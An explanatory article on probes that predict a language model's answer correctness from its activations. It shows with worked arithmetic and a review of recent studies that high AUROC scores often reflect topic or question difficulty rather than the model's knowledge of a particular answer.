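# When probes of a language model's activations learn topic difficulty instead of what the model knows

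## What a correctness probe reads and how it is scored

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations, the vectors that the model computes while it processes text. A correctness probe predicts whether the model's answer to a question is right. Related probes include truth probes, which sort true statements from false ones, and deception probes, which sort honest outputs from dishonest ones. A model often words a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so a reader can learn little about correctness from the text alone. If the activations contained a usable signal of the model's confidence, a developer could hold back doubtful answers or pass those questions to a stronger system.

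Correctness probes often score well, but a good score is hard to interpret because language models get some kinds of question right far more often than others. A probe that detected only the kind of question, and nothing about the specific answer, would still beat chance by a wide margin. Distinguishing it from a probe that tracks what the model knows requires careful definitions and a little arithmetic.

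### From activations to a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method for studying these vectors, which is to run *n* inputs through the model, save the hidden state at one chosen token and layer for each input, and stack the results into a table with *n* rows. The probe is trained only on this table, and the model stays fixed.

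A correctness probe needs one more column, a mark for each answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) gives about as plain a recipe as one could want. The researchers gave a model programming tasks and saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. They let the model write its code, ran each task's tests, and marked a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Then they fitted a logistic regression, which gives every number in the hidden state *h* a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

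p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Fitting adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that *p* is high for passes and low for fails. On tasks outside the training set, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second regression using only prompt length reached 0.657, so length alone predicts success to some degree. As a precaution, the researchers subtracted its linear contribution from the hidden states.

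Experiments differ in which layers and tokens the probe reads. *LUMOS* (2026) fits a separate regression at every layer and keeps the one that does best on a development set, while *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes linear probes that average their score over all the tokens in a text. Activations at the end of the question are the same for every answer sampled afterwards, so a probe that reads them gives every attempt the same score and cannot separate good attempts from bad ones. A probe that reads the end of the answer may be able to separate them.

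Researchers keep probes simple because a large classifier might compute the solution itself from other information in the activations. A weighted sum is less able to do this, though it still could. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares the method with decoding brain scans, where neuroscientists train linear classifiers on fMRI data to learn what information a brain region represents. Its example is a truth probe by Bürger and colleagues, which sorted unambiguous true and false statements with 94% accuracy from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. This result shows that a weighted sum can extract the distinction from that layer. It does not show whether the model uses the distinction when it answers, or whether the property the probe detects is truth.

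### AUROC

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of right answers a probe scores above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers it scores above that cut-off, as the cut-off moves. This area equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines AUROC as this chance.

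Suppose a probe scores three right answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones at 0.6 and 0.4. Of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the probe orders four correctly, ties one and gets one backwards. A tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Subtracting 0.3 from every score wouldn't change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A probe can have a high AUROC without being well calibrated, or the reverse. Its scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are right.

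### Five things the score might track

When a correctness probe gives an answer a high score, at least five different things could lie behind it. From the least specific to the most:

- The topic's difficulty, meaning how often the model answers correctly across all questions of one subject or type.
- The question's difficulty for models in general.
- The question's difficulty for this model, meaning how often it succeeds over repeated attempts. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, estimate this by sampling 5 or 50 answers to each problem and counting the correct ones.
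- The model's confidence in this attempt: how strongly it favours the answer it has just given over the alternatives.
- The truth of the answer.

These usually go together, which makes them hard to tell apart. The table gives four cases, enough for every pair to differ in at least one. The last column shows what happened, and each of the other cells shows the prediction one would make from its column alone.

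| Case | Topic | Question, for models in general | Question, for this model | Confidence in this attempt | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure question in an easy subject | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| A fact in a hard subject that few models know, but this one does | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| A hesitant slip on a familiar question | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
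| A confident error in an easy subject | right | right | right | right | wrong |

The obscure question needs little comment. A model that does well at geography will still fail on the chief town of some remote district.

The second row is common in practice. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) put trivia questions to three models of similar size and took six answers to each question from each model. On the TriviaQA question set, each model was right all six times on about two thirds of the questions, but the two thirds differed between models. For a typical pair of models, the questions that both knew made up about 82% of those that at least one knew. On Natural Questions, a harder set, the figure was about 64%.

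General difficulty is a serious rival explanation because activations encode it so clearly. On competition mathematics, Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted how hard human students found a problem (rank correlation 0.83 to 0.87) much better than the tested model's own success rate on the same problems (0.40 to 0.64). *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar gap between human ratings (0.88) and ratings derived from other language models (0.58). However, those two figures come from different problem sets, and the model-derived ratings are probably noisier.

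The experiment by Simhi and colleagues shows both slips and confident errors. They took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again under different prompts. Between 3% and 14% of the new answers were wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the plain prompt, but the Arctic fox when the prompt began with an instruction to be truthful. With everyday prompts, most of these errors came with low certainty. But between 9% and 43% of them, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty, were confident errors, made with high certainty about facts that the model could produce on request.

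In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. One hand-picked example proves little, but it shows that a model's probability of producing an answer can disagree with a probe's estimate of whether that answer is true for the same question.

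"Confidence" also covers several quantities. *Not One Belief* (2026) compares four of them on the same conversations: the confidence the model states in words, the likelihood it assigns to its answer, the probability it gives to "true" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and a probe. On the first turn, stated confidence barely beat chance as a predictor of correctness (AUROC 0.564), while the other three were near 0.85. After the user had tried to change the model's answer, the AUROC rose to 0.729 for stated confidence and fell to 0.630 for likelihood. The probe also became worse at predicting correctness and better at predicting which answer the model would keep, which is arguably a sixth candidate for the list.

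### Which of these are epistemic states

An epistemic state is what the model knows or believes about a particular question or claim, and how strongly. The model's confidence in its current answer is an epistemic state. A topic's difficulty is not, because it is a fact about a whole class of questions, and neither is a question's difficulty for models in general, which is a fact about the question and a population of systems. Whether the Arctic fox is Greenland's national animal is a fact about the world, not a state of the model, but the model's own assessment of that answer is a clear example of an epistemic state. If a probe still tracks truth after an experimenter has held the other four things fixed, it has presumably found such an assessment.

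A question's difficulty for a given model is hard to separate from what the model knows. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, it probably has the fact stored, which is knowledge. But a probe could predict that 95% from a simpler cue, such as a famous name in the question, without using anything the model has retrieved about that person. So the success rate is evidence of what the model knows, but a probe's estimate of it may not be.

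Gekhman and colleagues offer a stricter standard. They pair correct answers to a question with plausible incorrect ones, and define a model's knowledge of the fact, under a given scoring method, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Ties earn no credit, so a probe that gives every answer to a question the same score would get zero, however well it separated easy questions from hard ones.

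### Why the label does not settle it

The training label records only whether the answer was right or wrong, and all five candidates predict it. Logistic regression puts weight on whatever directions in the activations reduce its error, whether they encode the model's confidence or the subject of the question. If the subject is easier to extract, the probe will rely on the subject.

Gekhman and colleagues sort examples into four groups by whether the model knows the answer to the question and whether the answer given is correct. Researchers usually build a training set by having the model answer questions and marking each answer correct or wrong. Because models mostly answer correctly when they know the answer and wrongly when they don't, nearly all the examples fall into two groups, known-and-correct and unknown-and-wrong. A probe trained on these examples can succeed by learning whether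 the model knows the answer to the question, without learning whether the given answer is correct.

They address this by training mostly on questions the model knows. They kept questions where the model's top answer was correct and used that answer as the positive example. They then sampled at high temperature, which adds randomness, until the model produced a wrong answer to use as the negative example. Each question appears once under each label, so neither its subject nor its difficulty predicts the label. *LUMOS* also uses one correct and one incorrect answer per question.

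Pairing also has a risk. If the experimenter makes up the wrong answers, the model tends to find them improbable, and the probe may learn probability instead of correctness. Gekhman and colleagues cite both risks as reasons for their design but did not test whether either occurred in their data. Still, to the extent that it follows from the arithmetic alone, it seems right that the choice of training examples determines which of the five candidates can help the probe, and that an unpaired set of marked answers allows any of them to help.

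### A probe that knows only the subject

If a model answers 1,000 geography questions with 90% accuracy and 1,000 history questions with 30% accuracy, it gets 1,200 right (900 and 300) and 800 wrong (100 and 700). A probe that detects only the subject would output 0.9 for every geography question and 0.3 for every history question.

There are 1,200 × 800 = 960,000 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one.

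| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| geography | history | 630,000 | 1 | 630,000 |
| geography | geography | 90,000 | ½ | 45,000 |
| history | history | 210,000 | ½ | 105,000 |
| history | geography | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |

The credit adds up to 780,000, so the pooled AUROC, calculated over all questions together, is 780,000 / 960,000 = 0.8125. Within geography, all the scores are the same, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The same is true within history. A reader who saw only the pooled AUROC might well conclude that the probe had found the model's internal estimate of its own reliability.

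Other common measures would also fail to show that the probe is reading the subject. The probe is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers it rates at 0.9 are right, as are 30% of those it rates at 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, it predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing "right". Reading the subject also lowers the training loss. A regression that could output only the overall success rate of 0.6 would have an average loss of 0.673, and reading the subject reduces that to 0.468.

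Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, use a more extreme version of the same thought experiment. Their imaginary model gets "easy" questions right 95% of the time and "hard" ones 5% of the time. Its confidence score is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions its pooled AUROC would be 0.95. But it is useless for picking the best of several answers to one question, because they all get the same score.

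### Splitting the pooled score

The table of pairs suggests a general formula. Sort the pairs of right and wrong answers into those whose two members come from the same group and those whose members come from different groups. Then

pooled AUROC = λ × within + (1 − λ) × between

where λ is the share of pairs from the same group, "within" is the AUROC over those pairs, and "between" is the AUROC over the rest. It holds exactly, because it only splits an average into two parts. In the example, 300,000 of the 960,000 pairs share a subject, so λ = 0.3125. Over the other 660,000 the probe wins 630,000, which makes the between part 0.9545. And 0.3125 × 0.5 + 0.6875 × 0.9545 = 0.8125, as before.

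Suppose a better probe had the same between part but also ranked answers within each subject, with a within part of 0.7. Its pooled AUROC would be 0.875, only 0.06 higher than the first probe's, even though it has a fair amount of information within each subject and the first probe has none.

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) examined a model that predicted death after brain injury for 2,081 patients in 35 hospitals. They argued that when doctors choose whom to treat within a hospital, the ranking within hospitals is what matters. The overall score was 0.80 and the average within a hospital was about 0.77, so the model ranked patients almost as well within hospitals as overall. The within-hospital score ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 depending on how they weighted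 the hospitals. A probe's within-group score need not fall to 0.5 either; it depends on the probe and the data. The formula above requires weighting each group by its number of pairs, though a plain average over groups is also a legitimate summary.

Controlling for differences between groups of questions does not control for finer differences within each group. Suppose the geography questions consist of 500 about large countries, which the model answers with 98% accuracy, and 500 about small countries, which it answers with 82% accuracy. A probe that reads only the size of the country reaches an AUROC of 0.72 within geography, yet it carries no attempt-level information, which is information about whether a particular attempt will succeed beyond what the question's difficulty predicts. Isolating that information requires treating each question as its own group, with several answers per question.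 The AUROC computed this way is called the within-question AUROC. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the formula in this form and points out that any score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5.

With questions as groups, λ becomes tiny. If each of *G* groups has the same number of answers, and *p* is the share of right answers in a group, then

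λ = (1/G) × (average of p(1 − p)) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

where p̄ is the overall share of right answers. For the two subjects this gives ½ × 0.15 / 0.24 = 0.3125 again. The fraction on the right can never exceed 1, so λ is at most 1/G. With 2,000 questions and ten answers to each, no more than one pair in 2,000 compares answers to the same question, and a probe that went from chance to perfection on those pairs would gain at most 0.00025 in pooled AUROC.

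Real data look much like this. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored the reasoning of five models by how concentrated their next-token probabilities were, and found that 99.05% of the pairs of right and wrong answers came from different questions. For one such score, the best-known comparison, which pools all the pairs, gave 0.799, compared with 0.801 for pairs from different questions and 0.583 for pairs from the same question.

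Most probing experiments collect only one answer per question. Each question's *p* is then either 0 or 1, so *p*(1 − *p*) is always zero, and so is λ. No pair of answers shares a question, so the pooled AUROC equals the between part and the within-question AUROC is undefined. Adding more questions with one answer each does not help, and neither does a better probe. As Bulut observes, an experimenter cannot attribute the score to information about the attempt, however high it is, because difficulty alone could have produced it. The experimenter can fix this by sampling each question many times. Otherwise, the only option is to measure how well a predictor given the question, but none of the model's computation, can predict correctness, and to count only what the probe adds.

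## Predicting success from the question alone

A probe that reads the activations at the end of a question, before the model starts its answer, has no information about any particular attempt at an answer. It might still track how likely this particular model is to get the question right, and such probes provide some of the best evidence that activations contain an estimate of the model's own ability.

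Predicting success from the question alone goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They added an output to a language model and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the opposite label.

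### A direction trained on trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried a much simpler probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model three example questions with answers, then a new question, and saved the activations at its last token. The model answered at temperature 0, meaning that it always picked the most probable next token. The researchers then averaged the activations over the questions it got right (μ_true) and over those it got wrong (μ_false). The difference between the averages, w = μ_true − μ_false, is their "correctness direction". A new question's score is the distance its activations *h* lie along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

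score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Besides the two averages, the probe requires only a choice of layer. The layer was chosen using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of general trivia, and those questions were left out of the later tests. A probe this simple needs little training data. It gave decent results with 160 questions, and with 2,560 it did as well as with the full set of about 48,500.

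They trained the direction on TriviaQA and tested it on five other datasets. Three contain factual questions about the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won a given Olympic event. The fourth consists of sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and the fifth is GSM8K, which contains multi-step school-level word problems. Their question-only baseline, the "assessor", is a logistic regression on 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the question's text. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models, with both predictors trained on TriviaQA.

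| Test set | Correctness direction | Assessor | Models for which the direction did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held-out questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 1 of 6 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 6 of 6 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 6 of 6 |
| Sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 6 of 6 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 5 of 6 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 2 of 6 |

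On TriviaQA, the question's text predicted success better than the direction did for five of the six models. A second assessor, built from decision trees, scored 0.83 to 0.90 and beat the direction for all six. The TriviaQA scores are therefore no evidence that the direction picks up anything beyond the question. However, the comparison slightly disadvantages the activations, because a difference of averages is a cruder classifier than either assessor. The evidence for the direction comes from the other sets, where the assessors did much worse and the direction's scores mostly held up.

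The direction's ranking of questions transferred better than its cut-off did. For Ministral 8B, the direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on the cities questions, but with the cut-off fixed on TriviaQA, it classified them with only 50% accuracy, compared with 77% for a direction trained on cities.

GSM8K is the dataset on which a direction learned from trivia clearly fails. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and mathematical reasoning may rely on different internal mechanisms, but the good results on sums show that arithmetic itself is not the obstacle. The examples in their GSM8K prompt gave only final answers, and the models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, so the models were probably attempting multi-step problems without writing out the steps. When Lugoloobi and colleagues allowed their models thousands of tokens per answer, probes trained on MATH, a set of competition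 problems, ranked GSM8K questions with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 for six of the seven model configurations they tried. Activations can evidently help predict success on GSM8K, but a direction learned from trivia doesn't extract the relevant information.

### What transfer rules out

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues argue that the direction's success on unseen datasets indicates "a deeper signal than dataset-specific spurious features". In their view, the assessor relied on accidental patterns in the wording of TriviaQA that did not hold in other datasets, while the direction tracks the model's internal estimate of its competence.

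Transfer between datasets seems to rule out cues that predict success only in TriviaQA, such as a quiz writer's favourite phrase, because they wouldn't help with a list of cities. But a probe could still transfer by using a cue that predicts success in every dataset, and obscurity is an obvious candidate. A model is more likely to have learned which country Barcelona is in than which country Hungerford is in, and more likely to know Einstein's birth year than a minor politician's.

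A probe could predict success fairly well from the obscurity of a question's subject alone. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) groups questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and reports that LLaMA-3-8B recalled the right fact for 5% of the least-viewed group and 52% of the most-viewed. On an equal mix of those two groups, a probe that detected only which group a question belonged to would have an AUROC of 0.79. It would score the same on any new dataset with the same mix and success rates. Leaving out subjects of middling fame raises the score, but 0.79 is well within the range that the correctness direction achieved on cities and birth years.

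The individual scores fit both readings. Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B got right, Darwin and Einstein scored highest. A. A. Milne also scored near the top, though the model's answer was off by ten years, and the wrestler Yokozuna scored near the bottom. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of confidence, but a probe that measured fame would rank these people in much the same order.

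The sums are harder to explain this way because they contain no names. The size of the numbers and the operation probably predict success, and a general signal that a question is routine could cover both "5 plus 2" and a question about Einstein. That signal might be an estimate of the model's ability, or it might only reflect how common such content is in the training text. The assessors' poor scores on sums don't show which, because the assessors were trained only on trivia. A better test would compare questions about equally famous people, or sums with numbers of equal length, and check whether the probe's score still predicted which ones the model answered correctly.

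There is also some evidence against a single general signal. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that most of the directions they trained on the smaller datasets were nearly at right angles to one another, and they acknowledge that some had captured cues specific to their dataset. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-4B with medical questions and with reading-comprehension questions. Probes moved to a new dataset within reading comprehension still averaged 0.71, but transfer between the two kinds of task was at chance (0.50 one way and 0.49 the other). Transfer also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that correctness probes on Llama 3.2 3B kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when moved to a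 new dataset, while probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost all of theirs.

### Answers of "I don't know"

Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" to some questions, even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions had the lowest scores, below those the model answered incorrectly. The researchers conclude that the direction also captures confidence, and that a model gives this reply only when its confidence is very low.

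This is plausible, but "I don't know" was counted as a wrong answer in training. Part of the difference between the two averages may come from the model being about to abstain, which is not necessarily the same as lacking the fact.

Kazei marked each answer as right, wrong or a refusal. He scored each probe by the accuracy it added over the best of four predictors that had no access to the activations. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, Llama 3.2 3B refused 63% of the time. Its correctness probe added 24.9 percentage points, and still added 20.8 after he removed the refusals, so most of its advantage came from predicting whether an attempted answer would be right. Qwen3-1.7B refused fewer than 2% of the same questions, and its probe added only 4.4 points.

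On Kazei's own question set, Qwen3-1.7B refused only questions about things after the end of its training data, and nearly all of its refusals opened with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei also found a direction in the activations that separated questions the model would refuse from those it would answer wrongly, and pushed the activations along it just before the model began to write. A strong enough push made every answer open like a refusal, but about half of the answers that had been right still went on to give the correct fact. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers. At least in this model, readiness to refuse is separate from lacking the fact, so a probe's low score on "I don't know" questions is weak evidence that it tracks knowledge.

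### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

If a probe detects difficulty, it could be difficulty for people, for language models in general, or for the model being probed. Lugoloobi and colleagues could separate difficulty for people from difficulty for the probed model because they used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Each problem has a difficulty score derived from students' results, and the researchers also sampled the models' answers to the same problems.

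The probes predicted human difficulty better than they predicted the model's own success rate. The activations may not have contributed more to the first prediction, though, because the problem's wording alone may be enough to predict most of the human difficulty. To check, the researchers trained a predictor on TF-IDF features, which describe a text by its words, with extra weight for words that are rare in other texts. The table gives rank correlations. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI that users can set to reason briefly or at length.

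| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: TF-IDF | Own success rate: probe | Own success rate: TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The words in a problem already predict most of its difficulty for students. The probe improved on word-based predictions by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's own success rate, with a larger gain for the success rate in every row. The comparison is rough because scores above 0.74 leave less room for improvement, but it suggests that the activations contain information about the model's chance of success that is not in the word counts. Question length was a weak predictor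 of both (0.15 for human difficulty, 0.19 to 0.30 for the success rate).

The probes also beat the text baselines on most tests of plain success or failure, where success meant that a majority vote over five answers was right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, the AUROC was 0.85 for the probe, 0.76 for TF-IDF and 0.68 for length. The gap was wider on GSM8K, where the probe scored 0.78, TF-IDF 0.57 and length 0.59. But for single answers from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length did better than the probe, averaging 0.73 over the mathematics sets against 0.68.

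At every reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's results predicted the model's failures better than the students' ratings did. This is good evidence that the probe picks up more than human difficulty. But it could be detecting what is difficult for language models in general rather than for this model in particular. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with probes on a different model's activations.

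*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, is weaker counterevidence than it might seem. It covers 60 models and treats human ratings as the stable signal and model-derived ratings as the noisy one, but the model-derived ratings come from other models' results on a public leaderboard. A weak correlation with them is therefore little evidence of how well a model's activations predict its own success.

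The two papers mostly agree where they overlap. In both, human difficulty stays easy to decode as the model improves, while the model-derived measure becomes harder to decode. In the earlier paper, this happened as the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with rewards for correct answers. Probes for human difficulty held steady or improved, while probes for the leaderboard ratings lost up to half their performance in some layers. In the later paper, it happened as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. The papers disagree about which measure to rely on. The earlier one favours human ratings, whereas the later one warns that they may increasingly misdescribe how hard questions are for models. The later paper has the better evidence on predicting a model's failures, because it tested both predictors on the same failures.

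The earlier paper also gives reason to be cautious about human difficulty, because a model can encode it with very little ability to solve the problems. Models with only half a billion parameters presumably solve few AMC problems, yet they encode the students' ratings almost as well as the largest models do (correlations of 0.82 to 0.84, against 0.88).

### Longer reasoning

When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting from low to high, its success rate on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's average AUROC over three mathematics sets fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One might expect the lower AUROC, since the more a model works out after reading the question, the less its activations at the end of the question can determine the result.

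The average exaggerates the fall, though. About four fifths of the fall comes from AIME, a harder competition, where the test set has only 30 problems and the model at its high setting solves nearly all of them. An AUROC that depends on one or two failures is close to meaningless. On MATH, with 5,000 test problems, the probe did about equally well at both settings (0.85 and 0.86). The AMC set, which the average leaves out, is better evidence of a decline. The AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on its almost 3,000 test problems.

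Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B produced longer chains of reasoning on problems that students found hard, including many it could reliably solve. A long chain of reasoning is therefore a poor sign that the model will fail.

### Sending hard problems to stronger models

A probe that reads only the question can still save money, whichever kind of difficulty it has found. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that chooses among five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three settings. Each has its own probe, which estimates the chance *p* that it will answer correctly. The router picks the option with the highest value of

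p − λc

where *c* is the option's average cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the user cares about cost.

On MATH, sending every problem to GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting gave 92.0% accuracy for $40.00. The router reached 92.1% for $12.56, a saving of nearly 70%. But sending every problem to the medium setting, which requires no probe, cost only $11.78 and gave 91.4% accuracy, 0.7 percentage points less than the router.

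The router helped more on AIME 2025, where the medium setting solved only 83.3% of the problems. It matched the high setting's 93.3% for about a third less money, although with only 30 problems, that means two failures each. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone reached 94.5% accuracy for $0.43, and the router reached the same accuracy for $0.47. A simpler scheme passed a problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to GPT-OSS-20B at medium only when the first model's probe gave a low score. On MATH, this cost 17% less than always using the stronger model, with no loss of accuracy.

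## Subject area and question type as shortcuts

If a question's wording alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly, a probe on the model's activations may be picking up little more than the wording. *Quantifying Self-Awareness of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) aims to measure how much of a probe's score the wording could explain. It divides the information in an activation into two parts. The first concerns the question, such as its subject and format, and would be the same for any model. The second concerns the model, such as whether it has the fact. The paper counts a prediction as self-awareness only if it is based on the second part. Most of the data consists of short factual questions. The probe reads the activations just before the answer begins, so it cannot use the answer.

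### What gives the outcome away

Some questions have an incomplete answer key. In ParaRel, a collection of simple facts, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Many people have worked in several fields, so a model will often be marked wrong on "field of work" questions whatever it knows, and a probe can reduce its training loss by recognising this kind of question and predicting failure. Another dataset, SimpleQuestions, includes the question "What is a TV action show?" with a single title as the accepted answer. Because the labels for such questions can mark correct answers as wrong, a probe that read the model's knowledge perfectly would do worse on them than one that merely recognised the type of question.

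A probe can use the shortcut from the geography and history example when success rates differ greatly between subject areas. On ParaRel, LLaMA-3-8B's success rate is close to 0 or 1 for many subjects. ParaRel's "subjects" are types of fact, such as a person's field of work, so recognising the subject also reveals which answer keys are likely to be incomplete. Seo and colleagues describe a model that is weak on history but knows a lot about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that had learned only "history means failure" would wrongly predict that the model will fail on Lincoln. Outside trivia, *CG-Probes* (2026) warns that a probe trained to grade patients' messages to a hospital could do so by topic, since messages about liver metastases are easy to separate from messages about parking.

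A model that guesses at random gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost no open ones. On Mintaka, a set of 20,000 questions written by crowd workers, Seo and colleagues report that LLaMA-3-8B got 73% of yes-or-no questions right and 40% of those with a numerical answer. These rates by type don't fit well with the paper's overall rates. For HotpotQA, whose questions each require two or more facts, the paper gives 68% and 85% for the two question types but only 33% overall. The model probably does do better on easily guessed types, though, because its success rate on both datasets falls when the researchers remove those types.

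They also list other cues, such as questions whose answers change over time ("How old is Barack Obama?"). But they expect difficulty to be a rare shortcut within any one dataset, because they think its questions tend to be about equally hard. That is hard to accept, because the same model's success rate rises steeply with the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page.

### A small encoder as the baseline

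Nobody can list every cue of this kind, so Seo and colleagues estimate the cues' combined effect with a four-step measure they call the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE).

1. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answers every question, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They train a small three-layer network on LLaMA's activations to predict the marks. This is the probe.
3. They feed the same questions to Sentence-BERT, a model with 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a vector. They train a second network of the same design on these vectors to predict LLaMA's marks. The score of this second network is the AQE.
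4. They subtract the AQE from the probe's score and attribute the remainder to self-awareness.

The encoder has about 350 times fewer parameters than LLaMA, so it can hold few facts, and Seo and colleagues assume that these facts are unrelated to the ones LLaMA holds. The encoder also has no access to LLaMA's computation, so its predictions about LLaMA's errors must come from the question. They also assume that the encoder captures simple properties such as subject and format about as well as LLaMA does.

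On ParaRel, the encoder reached an AUROC of 0.826 without access to LLaMA. The probe, which read LLaMA's activations, did only slightly better, at 0.888. When the training data covered 15 of ParaRel's 31 subjects and the test data covered the other 16, the encoder fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703.

The table gives the results for LLaMA-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. "Explain" is a set of prompts that ask for an explanation of a named person, place or work.

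| Questions | Encoder, 8B | Probe, 8B | Gap, 8B | Encoder, 70B | Probe, 70B | Gap, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA, no two-way choices | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
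| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Mintaka, the same and new subjects | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

The gaps are calculated from the unrounded scores, and three of them correct subtraction errors in the paper. The paper also gives two encoder scores for the 8B model on the full HotpotQA set, 0.701 and 0.684. The table uses 0.701 because 0.684 looks like a copying error. Both that score and the accuracy printed above it are identical to those for another dataset, HaluEval.

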